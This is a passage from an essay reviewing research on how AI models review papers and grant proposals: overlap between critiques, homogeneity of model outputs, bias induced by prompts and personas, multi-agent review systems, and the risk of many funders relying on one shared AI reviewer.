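The AI reviewers seem to have shared a tendency to ignore what a field accepts as normal, which was the scientists' most frequent complaint, made in 54 of 260 written comments about weaknesses. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the material stays inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to share it. The model had applied a sensible general standard to a group with its own arrangements, much like the invented review's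 request to the tenants for a named owner. But that standard was openness, which has little to do with management. An outsider might also side with the model, because a custom can be bad even if everyone in the field accepts it.

### A year's change at a large conference

Few reviewers submit a model's text unchanged. Some ask a model to correct their English, others ask for ideas, and others paste in most of a review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how much critiques overlap in reviews that conferences and journals received, including nearly 300,000 from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A model listed the criticisms in each review, then grouped those that described the same problem with the same part of the paper.

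Average overlap between reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent for 2027. Reviewers wrote the two sets about a year apart, and both come from the same stage, before reviewers had finished discussing the papers. Overlap also rose in the latest years at two other machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in the F1000 and PLOS journals.

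Shorter reviews don't explain the rise, because the average ICLR review listed 7.2 problems in 2026 and 7.3 in 2027. But the effect on authors was smaller than the near-doubling suggests. Most problems still appeared in only one review, and three reviews of a paper together listed an average of 19.9 distinct problems in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027. The third review added an average of 6.12 problems that the other two had missed in 2026, and 5.46 in 2027.

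Gusev then used a detector called MELD to flag reviews that a model had probably written or edited. Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids confusing the effect of AI with differences between papers, since a paper with one glaring fault will get similar reviews from anybody. Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Across five groups of journals, the gap was 5.4 points. The gaps were also positive at all three conferences with a second detector.

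Models write in a recognisable style, so the grouping model might have matched flagged reviews because of their wording. To test this, Gusev took pairs of human reviews from before 2023 and had a model rewrite them while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised the measured overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9. Style could therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

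A high score from the detector doesn't produce the gap by itself, as it would if the detector picked out reviewers who raise common points with or without AI. Gusev applied the detector to reviews for the 2020 to 2023 conferences and treated the 45 per cent with the highest scores as flagged. Among the 2020 reviews, pairs with high scores overlapped 3.3 points less than other pairs, and by 2023 the difference was close to zero.

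The gap still isn't an estimate of the effect of AI use on a review, because reviewers choose whether to use a model. Someone short of time, or reviewing outside their specialism, might be more likely both to use a chatbot and to mention only the obvious problems. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove such differences between reviewers. The flags also don't reliably show whether a reviewer's points came from a model. MELD flagged about 40 per cent of human reviews that a model had only polished, and a reviewer who takes every point from a model but writes them up in their own words can avoid being flagged.

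Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. The same rise across all pairs would account for 3.7 points of the 9.3-point overall increase. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but Gusev describes this split as accounting, not as an effect of AI. The rise among unflagged reviews might come from AI use that the detector missed, or from something else that changed between the two years.

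The measurements also depend on models. When three other models repeated the whole analysis on a sample of the reviews, average overlap was between 10.9 and 14.8 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for the original model. Overlap at ICLR rose under every model, by 7.0 to 9.6 points. People checked how well the original model extracted problems from reviews, but nobody checked how it grouped them against human judgement, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

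An existing randomised experiment might provide something closer to a causal estimate. For ICML 2026, researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited use. Gusev reports that reviews were slightly longer under the policy that allowed limited use, and that scores and decisions barely changed. If most reviewers obeyed the ban, comparing critique overlap under the two policies would show how permission to use a model affects the variety of criticism.

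An overlap figure also leaves out what the shared problems were about. One clue comes from Ghosh and colleagues, whom Gusev cites. They found that AI reviewers took more than half of their listed weaknesses from papers' appendices. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses from appendices rose from 11.3 to 27.6 per cent between the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Reviewers who all use a model that searches the appendix could easily find the same points, which human reviewers who skip it would miss.

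### Questions that fit any paper

Models may also repeat themselves from one document to the next. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and style, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

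Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers were slightly more similar to each other than all other reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical pair of AI reviews was more alike than about 61 per cent of the other pairs. If there were no difference, that figure would be 50 per cent.

The difference was much larger when the researchers generated their own reviews of 60 of the papers, using AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646 for the GPT-5.1 reviewer and 0.553 for the Claude reviewer, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Real reviewers probably use a wider mix of models and prompts and edit the results, which would make their reviews less alike. The comparison group of real reviews also included some that people had written with AI help, so the figures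 for real reviews may understate the difference.

Stock questions explain part of the similarity. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the Claude reviewer's comments on 21.7 per cent of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1 per cent. Among studies of paper reviewing, this finding comes closest to the worry about the kitchen plan, that a model applies the same list of questions to every document. But the same phrase can introduce different criticisms, such as how a method handles missing data and how it handles long texts. Similarly, "who is responsible for the keys?" and "who is responsible for the rice?" could expose different problems.

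### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a prominent paper on similarity between models, covers everyday requests rather than reviews. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and most compared it to a river.

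Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that this baseline is too easy to beat. Two answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas have nothing in common.

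They proposed a stricter baseline of paired answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using original answers from 43 of the models, they found these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a model label each answer's main idea. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but human answers would be needed for comparison to tell whether most of it does.

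But Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real, though smaller than the original baseline made it appear. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs. Jiang and colleagues seem to have revised their paper, which now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

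The metaphors also show how much the result depends on what is counted. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors in the original answers and found a river in 90 per cent of them but weaving in only 3 per cent. They also collected 750 new answers from 15 other models, and 81 per cent of those included a river. The effective number of different metaphors in the new answers was 6.2, but some answers listed several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Similarly, an AI reviewer that lists 20 problems could appear to cover a broad range of concerns even if it puts the budget first every time.

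Neither team compared the models with people. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so they might choose that metaphor just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that models had written most of the submissions and left them out. The dispute therefore doesn't settle whether models' answers to such requests are less varied than people's.

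Research on reviewing does compare AI with humans. Baumann and colleagues used the same embedding model as the Hivemind paper and found that human reviews of the same ICLR paper had an average similarity of 0.811. Human reviewers would therefore also meet the 0.8 standard for a hivemind. AI reviews of the same papers averaged 0.882, and the relevant evidence is this 0.07 difference from human reviews. Embeddings mix style with substance, so Kim and colleagues' and Gusev's counts of shared criticisms are better evidence that AI reviewers raise the same points.

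### Theory, data and computing costs

Models and AI-assisted reviewers raising the same points would support the worry about managerial norms only if those points were managerial. Such points seem likely to appear in reviews for a management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,389 reviews that *Organization Science* received since 2021. A detector estimated how much of each review a model had written. By early 2026, more than 30 per cent of reviews contained some AI writing.

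The researchers counted words associated with five topics: theory, contribution, clarity, data and statistical analysis. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual emphasis, so a reviewer who always writes about theory wouldn't distort the result. This is an advantage over Gusev's comparison, which couldn't separate AI use from the habits of the people who use it. Going from no AI writing to a fully AI-written review was associated with a shift of 0.25 standard deviations towards theory and 0.28 away from data. Any changes in the other three topics were too small to distinguish from chance.

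Mostly AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics than reviews with no detected AI writing. When the researchers plotted each review by its mix of topics, the mostly AI-written ones took up a smaller area, even when the researchers compared equal numbers of each. But counting words is a crude way to measure a review's topics. "Framework" and "mechanism" both counted as theory words, so if a model used them often, its reviews would seem more focused on theory than they were.

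Gartenberg and colleagues found that editors rejected papers at about the same rate regardless of how much AI writing the reviews contained. The researchers think editors probably ignored the reviews with more AI writing or relied on the human ones. But their estimate is imprecise, and entirely AI-written reviews could have made rejection anywhere from 8 percentage points less likely to 17 points more likely.

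Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found a different emphasis when they compared reviews of 300 machine-learning papers. Models made more complaints than people did about missing comparisons and fewer about computing costs. All three models received the same instructions, based on the conference's guidance to reviewers. The researchers report no statistical test of the differences between themes, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

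These two results count against the simplest version of the managerial account, in which models' critiques always call for metrics and budgets. If that were true, AI would have pushed management scholars towards data, and models would have mentioned computing costs more often than people did. Instead, AI writing was associated with less emphasis on data, and the models mentioned computing costs less often.

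The machine-learning result doesn't refute the worry about plans. In a paper, data are evidence for a claim about the world, not a measure of performance like a KPI. The computing power a method needs isn't quite a budget either. But a request to compare a new method with existing ones is a request for measurement, which belongs to Boltanski and Thévenot's industrial order. The result therefore counts more against a preoccupation with resources than against one with measurement.

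AI reviewers may exaggerate whatever critics in a field usually ask for, which would explain both results. Management journals tend to demand a theoretical contribution, and machine-learning conferences expect comparisons with other methods. The emphasis on theory doesn't seem to carry over to every field. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and found that the human reviews put more emphasis on scientific framing and on guiding revisions. The AI reviews did more to connect different parts of a paper and to set out their arguments explicitly.

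If AI reviewers exaggerate the usual criticisms in a field, they might still ask the tenants for a budget and targets, because people who review plans in writing often ask for them. But the criticism should then change with the type of document. The same model might tell a novelist that the middle chapters drag and never mention a budget.

### Scores for grants and papers

If all models applied the same standards in the same way, they should rank documents in much the same order. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, using 142 publicly available applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. They had several medium-sized open models score each application on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence.

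The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.34, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. Sandström and Thelwall call this moderate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models would agree about 62 per cent of the time on which of two randomly chosen applications was better, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The table shows this alongside figures from two other studies.

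| Documents | Two models | A model and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish fellowship applications, 1994 (Sandström and Thelwall) | 0.34 | 0.22 | about 0.59 |
| UK grant applications, 2023 (Thelwall and colleagues) | – | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (Baumann and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.15 | – |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, the Swedish figure for agreement between models and people uses the experts' average scores, while the UK figure compares the best model with individual reviewers. But in both studies that report agreement between models, the models agreed more with each other than with people, which is consistent with a shared AI standard. In the Swedish study, however, the models agreed with each other less than the human reviewers did, which is hard to reconcile with strong convergence.

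The human reviewers in Sweden had an advantage because they could consider an applicant's past achievements, while the models saw only the proposal. The models' scores may also be noisy. When Thorne and colleagues repeated AI reviews of grant proposals, much of the variation in scores was unrelated to the proposals. Such noise lowers the correlation between two models even if both apply the same standard. The Swedish figures are best treated as rough because they come from only 142 old applications of one type.

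Models also differ in how highly they score papers. On the 300 machine-learning papers, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that Gemini's typical score for an accepted paper was 8 out of 10, while GPT-5.4 and Claude typically gave 6. Gemini also gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, and neither of the others gave any rejected paper that score. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the GPT reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and the Claude reviewer 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

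Reviewers can make the same criticisms and still give different scores. Two models could both point out that the kitchen plan has no budget, but one could treat this as a reason to reject the plan and the other as something to fix before opening. Reviewers can also give the same score for different reasons. One might give the plan 4 out of 10 because it lacks a budget, and another might give it 4 because nobody has consulted the older residents.

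Repetition will also depend on how many different models reviewers use. Gusev cites work by Guo showing that the content of AI critiques differs between model families and even between versions of the same model. So three committee members who consult three different models should get somewhat more varied criticism of the plan than three who all use the same one.

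## Can instructions, personas or mixed panels widen the criteria?

A model's feedback to the tenants may call for a budget and a named owner only because the prompt gave it no other criteria. In that case, adding a sentence to the prompt might solve the problem. If the feedback would call for them regardless of the prompt, the tenants need another reviewer. Earlier evidence is mixed. ChatGPT applied Bacchi's critical method well on request, but better prompts hardly changed the models' advice in the strategy study. Nobody seems to have tested how instructions change models' criticism of an ordinary plan, and the closest experiment used sociology articles.

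### Judging from one side of a dispute

Sociologists from different schools of thought disagree about what counts as good work, as a tenant and a programme officer might disagree about what makes a good plan. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, tested whether a sentence or two of instruction could make a model judge work by one school's standards.

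In the first experiment, ChatGPT named eight pairs of rival schools and wrote database searches to find articles from each school. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored 1,490 articles from their titles and abstracts, using the one-to-four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment. Every prompt included the official guidance for assessors, which covers originality, significance and rigour, and only the reviewer's position changed between prompts.

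| Position | What the prompt told the model |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing about schools |
| Follower | It follows the article's own school |
| Antagonistic follower | It follows the article's school and opposes the rival one |
| Opponent | It follows the rival school |
| Antagonistic opponent | It follows the rival school and opposes the article's |

The model scored each article five times from each position, because it gives most articles three stars and a single score reveals little. Articles scored highest on average when the model followed their own school, but only slightly higher than under the neutral prompt. Opposition had a larger effect, with the antagonistic opponent giving 14 of the 16 schools their lowest average score, often by a wide margin.

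The searches were imprecise, though. When one of the researchers checked 200 articles without seeing their labels, only 66 per cent belonged to the school they were meant to represent. Thelwall and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with five better-defined pairs and 3,940 articles, and the same kind of check found that 87 per cent matched. In the new prompts, they described each school's beliefs without naming the school, and in the harshest version they told the model only to "attach less value" to the other belief. That version still produced the lowest average for seven of the ten schools. For six of the seven, the neutral and follower averages were outside its 95 per cent confidence interval, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

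In the largest shift, which is also the most relevant to plans, a model given positivist beliefs scored interpretivist articles substantially lower than a neutral model did. Positivists hold that science can objectively measure regularities in the social world, while interpretivists hold that no standpoint is neutral and that people create meaning in everyday interaction. By analogy, a funder whose prompt commends measurable results might lower the tenants' score without telling the model to penalise plans that lack such results.

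Reviewers who believed in one school didn't always give lower scores to articles from another. Marxist and materialist feminist articles scored no lower with a reviewer from the more cultural school each was paired with. Articles based on computer simulation and network analysis scored much lower with a believer in critical data studies, which examines the values hidden in data, only when the prompt told that reviewer to attach less value to them.

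Telling a model to support a view raised its assessments only a little, while telling it to oppose one lowered them more. This matters for widening a model's criteria. Telling a model that it believes in shared decisions might barely help the tenants' plan, while telling it to oppose managerial thinking might lead it to dismiss a sensible question about food safety. In the first experiment, antagonistic followers were also harsher than expected towards articles from their own school. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model becomes more cautious in general when told that it opposes something.

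The written comments didn't reveal any of this. Thelwall and colleagues found no report that gave the article's school as a reason for a low score. One report with a low score asked for "deeper theoretical engagement", which could apply to almost any article. Similarly, tenants whose plan received a low score from a model prompted with a funder's beliefs might read only that the plan "lacks detail".

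The neutral model usually gave both schools in a pair similar scores, so the experiments show that a prompt can create a bias, not that the model already had one. The researchers also measured scores without tracking which criticisms changed, so a model could have lowered a score without making any new criticism.

### Better arguments for the same points

Yang and colleagues did look at the criticisms. They had Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, review 600 machine-learning papers twice, once with ordinary conference instructions and once with an "expert" prompt. The expert prompt stressed the importance of the research, its contribution to theory, alternative explanations and whether the evidence supported the claims. The first row of the table below shows the share of criticisms about a paper's ideas, significance or limitations rather than its facts and procedures. The second shows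 how fully the criticisms were argued, on a scale from 1 for a bare assertion to 5 for a criticism that deals with counter-arguments.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms about ideas, significance or limitations | 38% | 41% | 45% |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.77 | 2.96 | 1.58 |
| Questions that point to a concrete revision | 36% | 31% | 44% |

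The expert prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap between what the model criticised and what human reviewers criticised. It changed how the model argued much more, and this moved the model further from the human reviewers, who mostly asserted their criticisms with little support. The model's questions also became less useful for guiding revision. A reader could easily mistake the better-argued review for one with broader concerns.

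Gemma also labelled the criticisms. In a check of 150, its labels matched a person's 78 per cent of the time on whether a criticism concerned ideas or significance, but only 65 per cent on whether it included proper reasoning. The size of the increase in depth is therefore uncertain.

Personas may have a similarly shallow effect. *PeerCheck* (2026) had three models review papers as a professor, a doctoral student, an undergraduate and an industry expert, and compared the words they used most. DeepSeek-V3 put "theoretical" concepts first in every role. Only its secondary emphasis changed, for example towards "novel" contributions when it played the doctoral student. Word frequency is weak evidence of what a review criticises, but this pattern would fit a persona changing a model's secondary priorities and not its main one. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites a study by Zheng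 and colleagues in which adding a single persona didn't necessarily improve results. Several personas could help, but their quality mattered more than their number.

Sometimes a model seems not to follow the stated standard at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, check each of a set of answers to health questions against a criterion, and then reversed the criterion. An answer that passes for naming a dose, for example, should fail when the criterion forbids naming one. The verdict changed for only 17 per cent of the answers written by one model and 32 per cent of those written by another. Another small model had written the reversed criteria. GPT-4.1 did far better when Jia and colleagues asked it to match answers to stated preferences. The strongest current models probably follow a clear criterion most of the time,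 but small free models may not.

Newer models have a different weakness, a preference for confident writing, which rewording the prompt didn't remove. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 504 machine-learning papers to sound more or less confident while keeping their content. Six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured the confident versions. Different versions of the reviewing prompt didn't change the direction or significance of the effects. The reviewers also raised substantially different arguments about the same research. Part of the penalty may be fair, since the hesitant versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, and a heavily qualified claim is arguably a weaker one. But the tenants, who write "we hope to open two evenings a week", might get different criticism than a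 consultant would for the same plan in a firmer tone.

### Gathering more before judging

A developer can have a model collect material before it writes a review, instead of telling it whom to imitate. In ScholarPeer, a system from Google, one part searches the literature on a paper's topic, another writes a short history of the field, and a third looks for competing methods the paper should have tested. A fourth generates sceptical questions about the paper and answers them, and the last writes the review.

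*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) also introduces a review diversity score. A system reviews the same paper three times, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of each pair of reviews, so three identical reviews would score 0.

| Reviewer | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on past reviews | 0.01–0.02 |
| Single general-purpose models, with or without web search | 0.21–0.25 |
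| Other systems with several AI agents | 0.20–0.26 |
| ScholarPeer | 0.31 |
| Human reviewers | 0.43 |

The fine-tuned models wrote almost the same review every time. The other multi-agent systems were about as varied as a single model, although at least one of them simulates a discussion among reviewers. The score compares only finished reviews, so it misses any disagreement that a system removes earlier. The council of personas that reviewed grant proposals may have lost disagreement in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.23 alone, and ScholarPeer, which runs on it, closed about 40 per cent of the gap between that score and people's. Goyal and colleagues suggest that separate runs find different papers, which lead to different questions, but they didn't test which part of the system produces the variety.

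A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of criteria. The human reviews varied far more in length than ScholarPeer's, which probably raised their score. The choice of embedding model also matters. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.57 here, but 0.81 in the study by Baumann and colleagues, which used another embedding model and papers from a later year of the same conference. The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" showed that similarity means little without a fair comparison, which the human reviews at least provide in this case.

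Three reviews of the kitchen plan could be varied but still entirely managerial if one discussed the budget, another the risk register and the third the indicators. ScholarPeer's searches give it more facts about a field, but it still follows a conference's reviewing guidelines, so its three reviews apply the same standards to different evidence.

*EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) searches the web for evaluation criteria. Given a request such as "help me draft an academic talk", a model writes three search queries about how to do that kind of task well. The system retrieves up to 30 web pages for each query, rates them for expertise and relevance, and keeps the best five. It extracts advice from those pages and combines it into a ranked list of criteria, for instance that a talk should focus on big-picture questions. The full version adds criteria that the model produces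 without searching.

The researchers checked how many criteria written or approved by people appeared on the lists. The full version covered 74 per cent with an average of 55 criteria, while a model asked to list 60 criteria covered 69 per cent. The searches therefore helped, but asking the model for a long list already produced most of the criteria people had written or approved. This supports the view that a model uses its usual criteria by default and can produce many others. However, the study used GPT-4o-mini on writing tasks, so coverage might differ for plans and for newer models.

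Annotators called 58 per cent of the web-based criteria obvious, compared with 78 per cent of those on the model's own long list. But they rated the web-based criteria slightly less useful, at 2.46 out of 3 compared with 2.67.

For the tenants, the choice of web pages would matter most. EvalAgent's instructions give the top rating to sources such as governments, universities and highly esteemed organisations, and the bottom one to personal blogs without credentials. This is a reasonable way to filter out junk, but a search for how to plan a community kitchen would then favour the institutions that publish logframes and grant checklists, and could exclude the diary of somebody who has cooked for an estate for ten years. The practical knowledge Scott describes is already hard to write down, and these ratings could exclude it even when someone without credentials has done so.

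### Asking the applicant

Fast Forward, an organisation that works with technology nonprofits, built a set of prompts to help funders read proposals. In the first version, a model rated each of 18 aspects of a proposal as adequate, lacking or missing, according to *Robots Dating Robots* by Kleper, Fast Forward's AI adviser. Kleper wanted Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to give the same answers, assuming that nobody would trust the prompts otherwise.

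The models often disagreed. One said that a nonprofit had adequate technical staff, and another said that it didn't, because the staff were contractors. When Kleper challenged a model, it reversed its verdict and then reversed it again. But the notes accompanying the conflicting verdicts were usually sound, and both raised matters a funder might want to discuss. Kleper concluded that disagreement is a problem if you're asking for a verdict but "a feature if you're asking for coverage". The team rewrote the prompts to produce questions, so the model might now suggest discussing the relationship with the contractors and whether to develop the skill in-house.

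A question gives applicants a chance to explain their plan. If a funder asks the tenants who is responsible for the kitchen, they can describe the weekly meeting, and the funder may learn that the plan already covers this. If the funder instead gives a verdict of "no named owner", the matter is decided before the tenants hear of it.

Changing the verdicts to questions had less effect on the criteria. The 18 prompts in Fast Forward's *AI Proposal Assessment Tool* still cover measurable outcomes, growth, staff capacity and finance. If a proposal has no budget, the model should note that the funder ought to request one "before proceeding", so a budget is still a condition. Other prompts are broader. One asks whether the people who will use or benefit from the technology have a role in developing it, a civic question that was absent from GiveWell's examples. Several tell the model that a missing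 detail may reflect the format of the application rather than a lack of planning. A person wrote these considerations into the prompts, and every model that a funder uses with them will now raise them. Fast Forward hasn't published a test of whether funders make better decisions with the questions than with the verdicts.

### A prompt for the kitchen plan

The prompt below applies some of these lessons to the tenants' page. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

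> Here is a one-page plan for a kitchen that tenants will run on their estate. Before criticising it, tell us in two or three sentences what you think its purpose is, or its purposes if there are several. Then stop and let us correct you. After that, judge the plan by this standard: everyone the kitchen affects should be able to take part in decisions about it and challenge them. Give up to five weaknesses, the most serious first, and quote the line each one concerns. Separately, give up to three problems that could make somebody ill, leave us in debt or force us to close. If you ask for a number, a target or an indicator, say who would use it, what they would decide with it, and whether we could reach it in a way we would call a failure. If you have no good answer, leave the request out. Finally, list what you would need to ask people on the estate.

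The pause after the first paragraph lets the tenants correct a mistaken purpose before the model builds a review on it. They don't have to agree on one purpose, so one can want to feed children and another to meet the neighbours. The prompt spells out the standard because a model might take a word like "accountability" to mean a named manager. It doesn't tell the model to oppose management, since in the sociology experiments opposition had larger and less predictable effects than support. Listing dangers separately lets the review still include the fridge log.

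A good reply might point out that the meeting has no quorum and that diners from outside the estate have no vote. It might still ask for a count of diners, because whoever shops on Monday needs to know how much rice to buy. It should leave out a target of sixty meals a week, because handing out boxes would meet it.

But a model can produce a reason for almost anything. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the expert prompt changed the arguments much more than the subjects. This prompt could do the same, and the tenants would then get the old requests for metrics with a paragraph defending each. They would have to judge the reasons themselves. They could also run the bare request and the longer prompt ten times each in fresh sessions, and count how many requests for metrics each produces and how many points would lead them to change the plan. The second count is needed because a prompt can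 make criticism more varied by adding points that nobody can use, such as a comment on the colour of the plates.

Choosing the standard is a harder problem. The tenants would probably ask for a civic review because they already believe in deciding together, and that review would leave out the neighbour on the third floor who cooks for two widowers. They could request a second review based on trust between neighbours and read the two side by side, without having a model merge them. But that works only if someone at the meeting thinks of trust as a standard.

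Even then, the model's review could include the question of who already feeds people on the estate but not the answer, because the plan doesn't contain it. In the comparison of reviews of *Nature* papers, one AI reviewer added points the human panel had missed, but a second and third would have added much less. Tenants who already have one AI review would probably learn more by taking the plan to the third floor than by pasting it into another chatbot.

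## What happens to institutional judgement when AI review becomes routine?

The tenants can ignore a chatbot that criticises their kitchen plan for having no budget. They have less choice if a funder uses a similar model to review their grant application. How much the model's tendencies affect the funder's judgement depends partly on whether the model screens out applications, advises the people who judge them, or makes the decision itself.

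### Where AI reviewers are in use

La Caixa, a Spanish foundation that funds research, uses language models to score proposals, according to Sandström and Thelwall. Experts then take a quick look at those with the lowest scores. If two experts also judge a proposal weak, la Caixa rejects it without commissioning the usual three detailed reviews. The model can't reject a proposal by itself, but its scores determine which proposals get this extra check. So far this has only slightly reduced the number of reviews the foundation needs.

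*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), a study of a national funding programme in India, warns that there is little evidence on whether models suit early proposal screening. Most funders' experiments have concerned separate administrative tasks rather than the kinds of error automated screeners make.

*How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) reports that 189 charitable foundations had adopted a free tool called Grant Guardian by July 2025. The tool produces a scorecard of a charity's financial health from its tax forms or audited accounts, using criteria and weights chosen by each foundation. At the GitLab Foundation, a bad result doesn't rule an applicant out, and programme officers may ask for an explanation. The tool is managerial by design, but its scorecard is advisory and covers only one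 part of an application, while people assess the rest.

Computer-science conferences have tried more varied arrangements. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe several official trials:

| Venue | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Suggests changes to a reviewer's own review, which the reviewer may ignore |
| AAAI 2026 | Writes an extra review and summarises the discussion, while people evaluate and decide |
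| TMLR, a journal | Assesses whether a paper is sound |
| EMNLP 2026 | Writes reviews that only the authors see, after they have replied to the human reviewers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Assists some volunteer reviewers, chosen at random, in one of two ways |

None of these funders or conferences is reported to let a model make the final decision. But reviewers also use models without permission. In a survey after the 2026 ICML conference, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers whom the organisers had banned from using language models admitted to using one. ChatGPT made up 53 per cent of the tools that reviewers named, Claude 23 per cent and Gemini 15 per cent, so an institution's reviewers can take advice from the same model even if the institution did not choose it.

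### Ten funders with one opinion

Suppose the tenants send their plan to ten funders, each with a 20 per cent chance of accepting it. If the funders decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the tenants have about an 89 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. If all ten funders instead adopt the verdict of one AI reviewer that has the same 20 per cent chance of accepting the plan, they will all accept or all refuse, and the tenants' chance falls to 20 per cent.

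With 100 such plans, the funders would make about 200 offers in both cases. Independent funders would spread these over about 89 plans, while funders with a shared verdict would give them all to about 20 plans, with ten offers per plan. No funder would notice the difference from its own records, because its acceptance rate would be the same.

Real funders fall between these extremes, because they already partly agree about which plans are strong and wouldn't all follow an AI reviewer every time. The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. In every row, a funder accepts 20 per cent of plans on average.

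| How the ten funders decide | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same chance for every plan | 89% |
| Independently, but accepting 35% of the time for the stronger half of plans and 5% for the weaker half | 69% |
| Each follows the shared verdict half the time and otherwise decides independently | 72% |
| Each follows the shared verdict nine times in ten | 35% |
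| All follow the shared verdict every time | 20% |

The 69 per cent is an average of 99 per cent for stronger plans and 40 per cent for weaker ones, so some of the plans that a shared verdict shuts out are weak ones that would have been funded by luck. In the table, most of the damage occurs when nearly every funder follows the AI nearly all the time, so a little independence prevents much of it.

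The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call a shared decision-maker of this kind an algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they model two firms that hire in turn from the same candidates. They prove that even when a shared algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, and each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, the two firms together can hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters. This can happen because the second firm to choose must take the highest-ranked candidate left on the shared list, who may be worse on average than the one its own recruiters would have picked.

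This proof shows what can happen in a market but doesn't measure a real one, and grants differ from jobs because two funders can support the same plan. It does show that sharing a more accurate reviewer won't necessarily lead to better decisions overall, so greater accuracy alone is not enough to justify shared AI review.

The weakest assumption here is that many funders share one AI reviewer. Nobody seems to have shown that funders take their verdicts on whole plans from the same model. Grant Guardian's users share a tool but set their own weights, and different models' scores for the Swedish fellowship applications correlated only moderately. There is better evidence on whether people follow a model's advice.

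### How far screeners follow a recommendation

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. MIT Solve staff normally reject about half of all applications before outside judges see them. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real applications to a 2024 challenge on fair access to health care. Of these, 72 were experts, such as staff and judges, and the others were students or recent graduates.

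The screeners checked each application against five criteria, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. MIT Solve's staff regarded three criteria as factual, such as whether the applicants had at least a prototype. They saw the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on.

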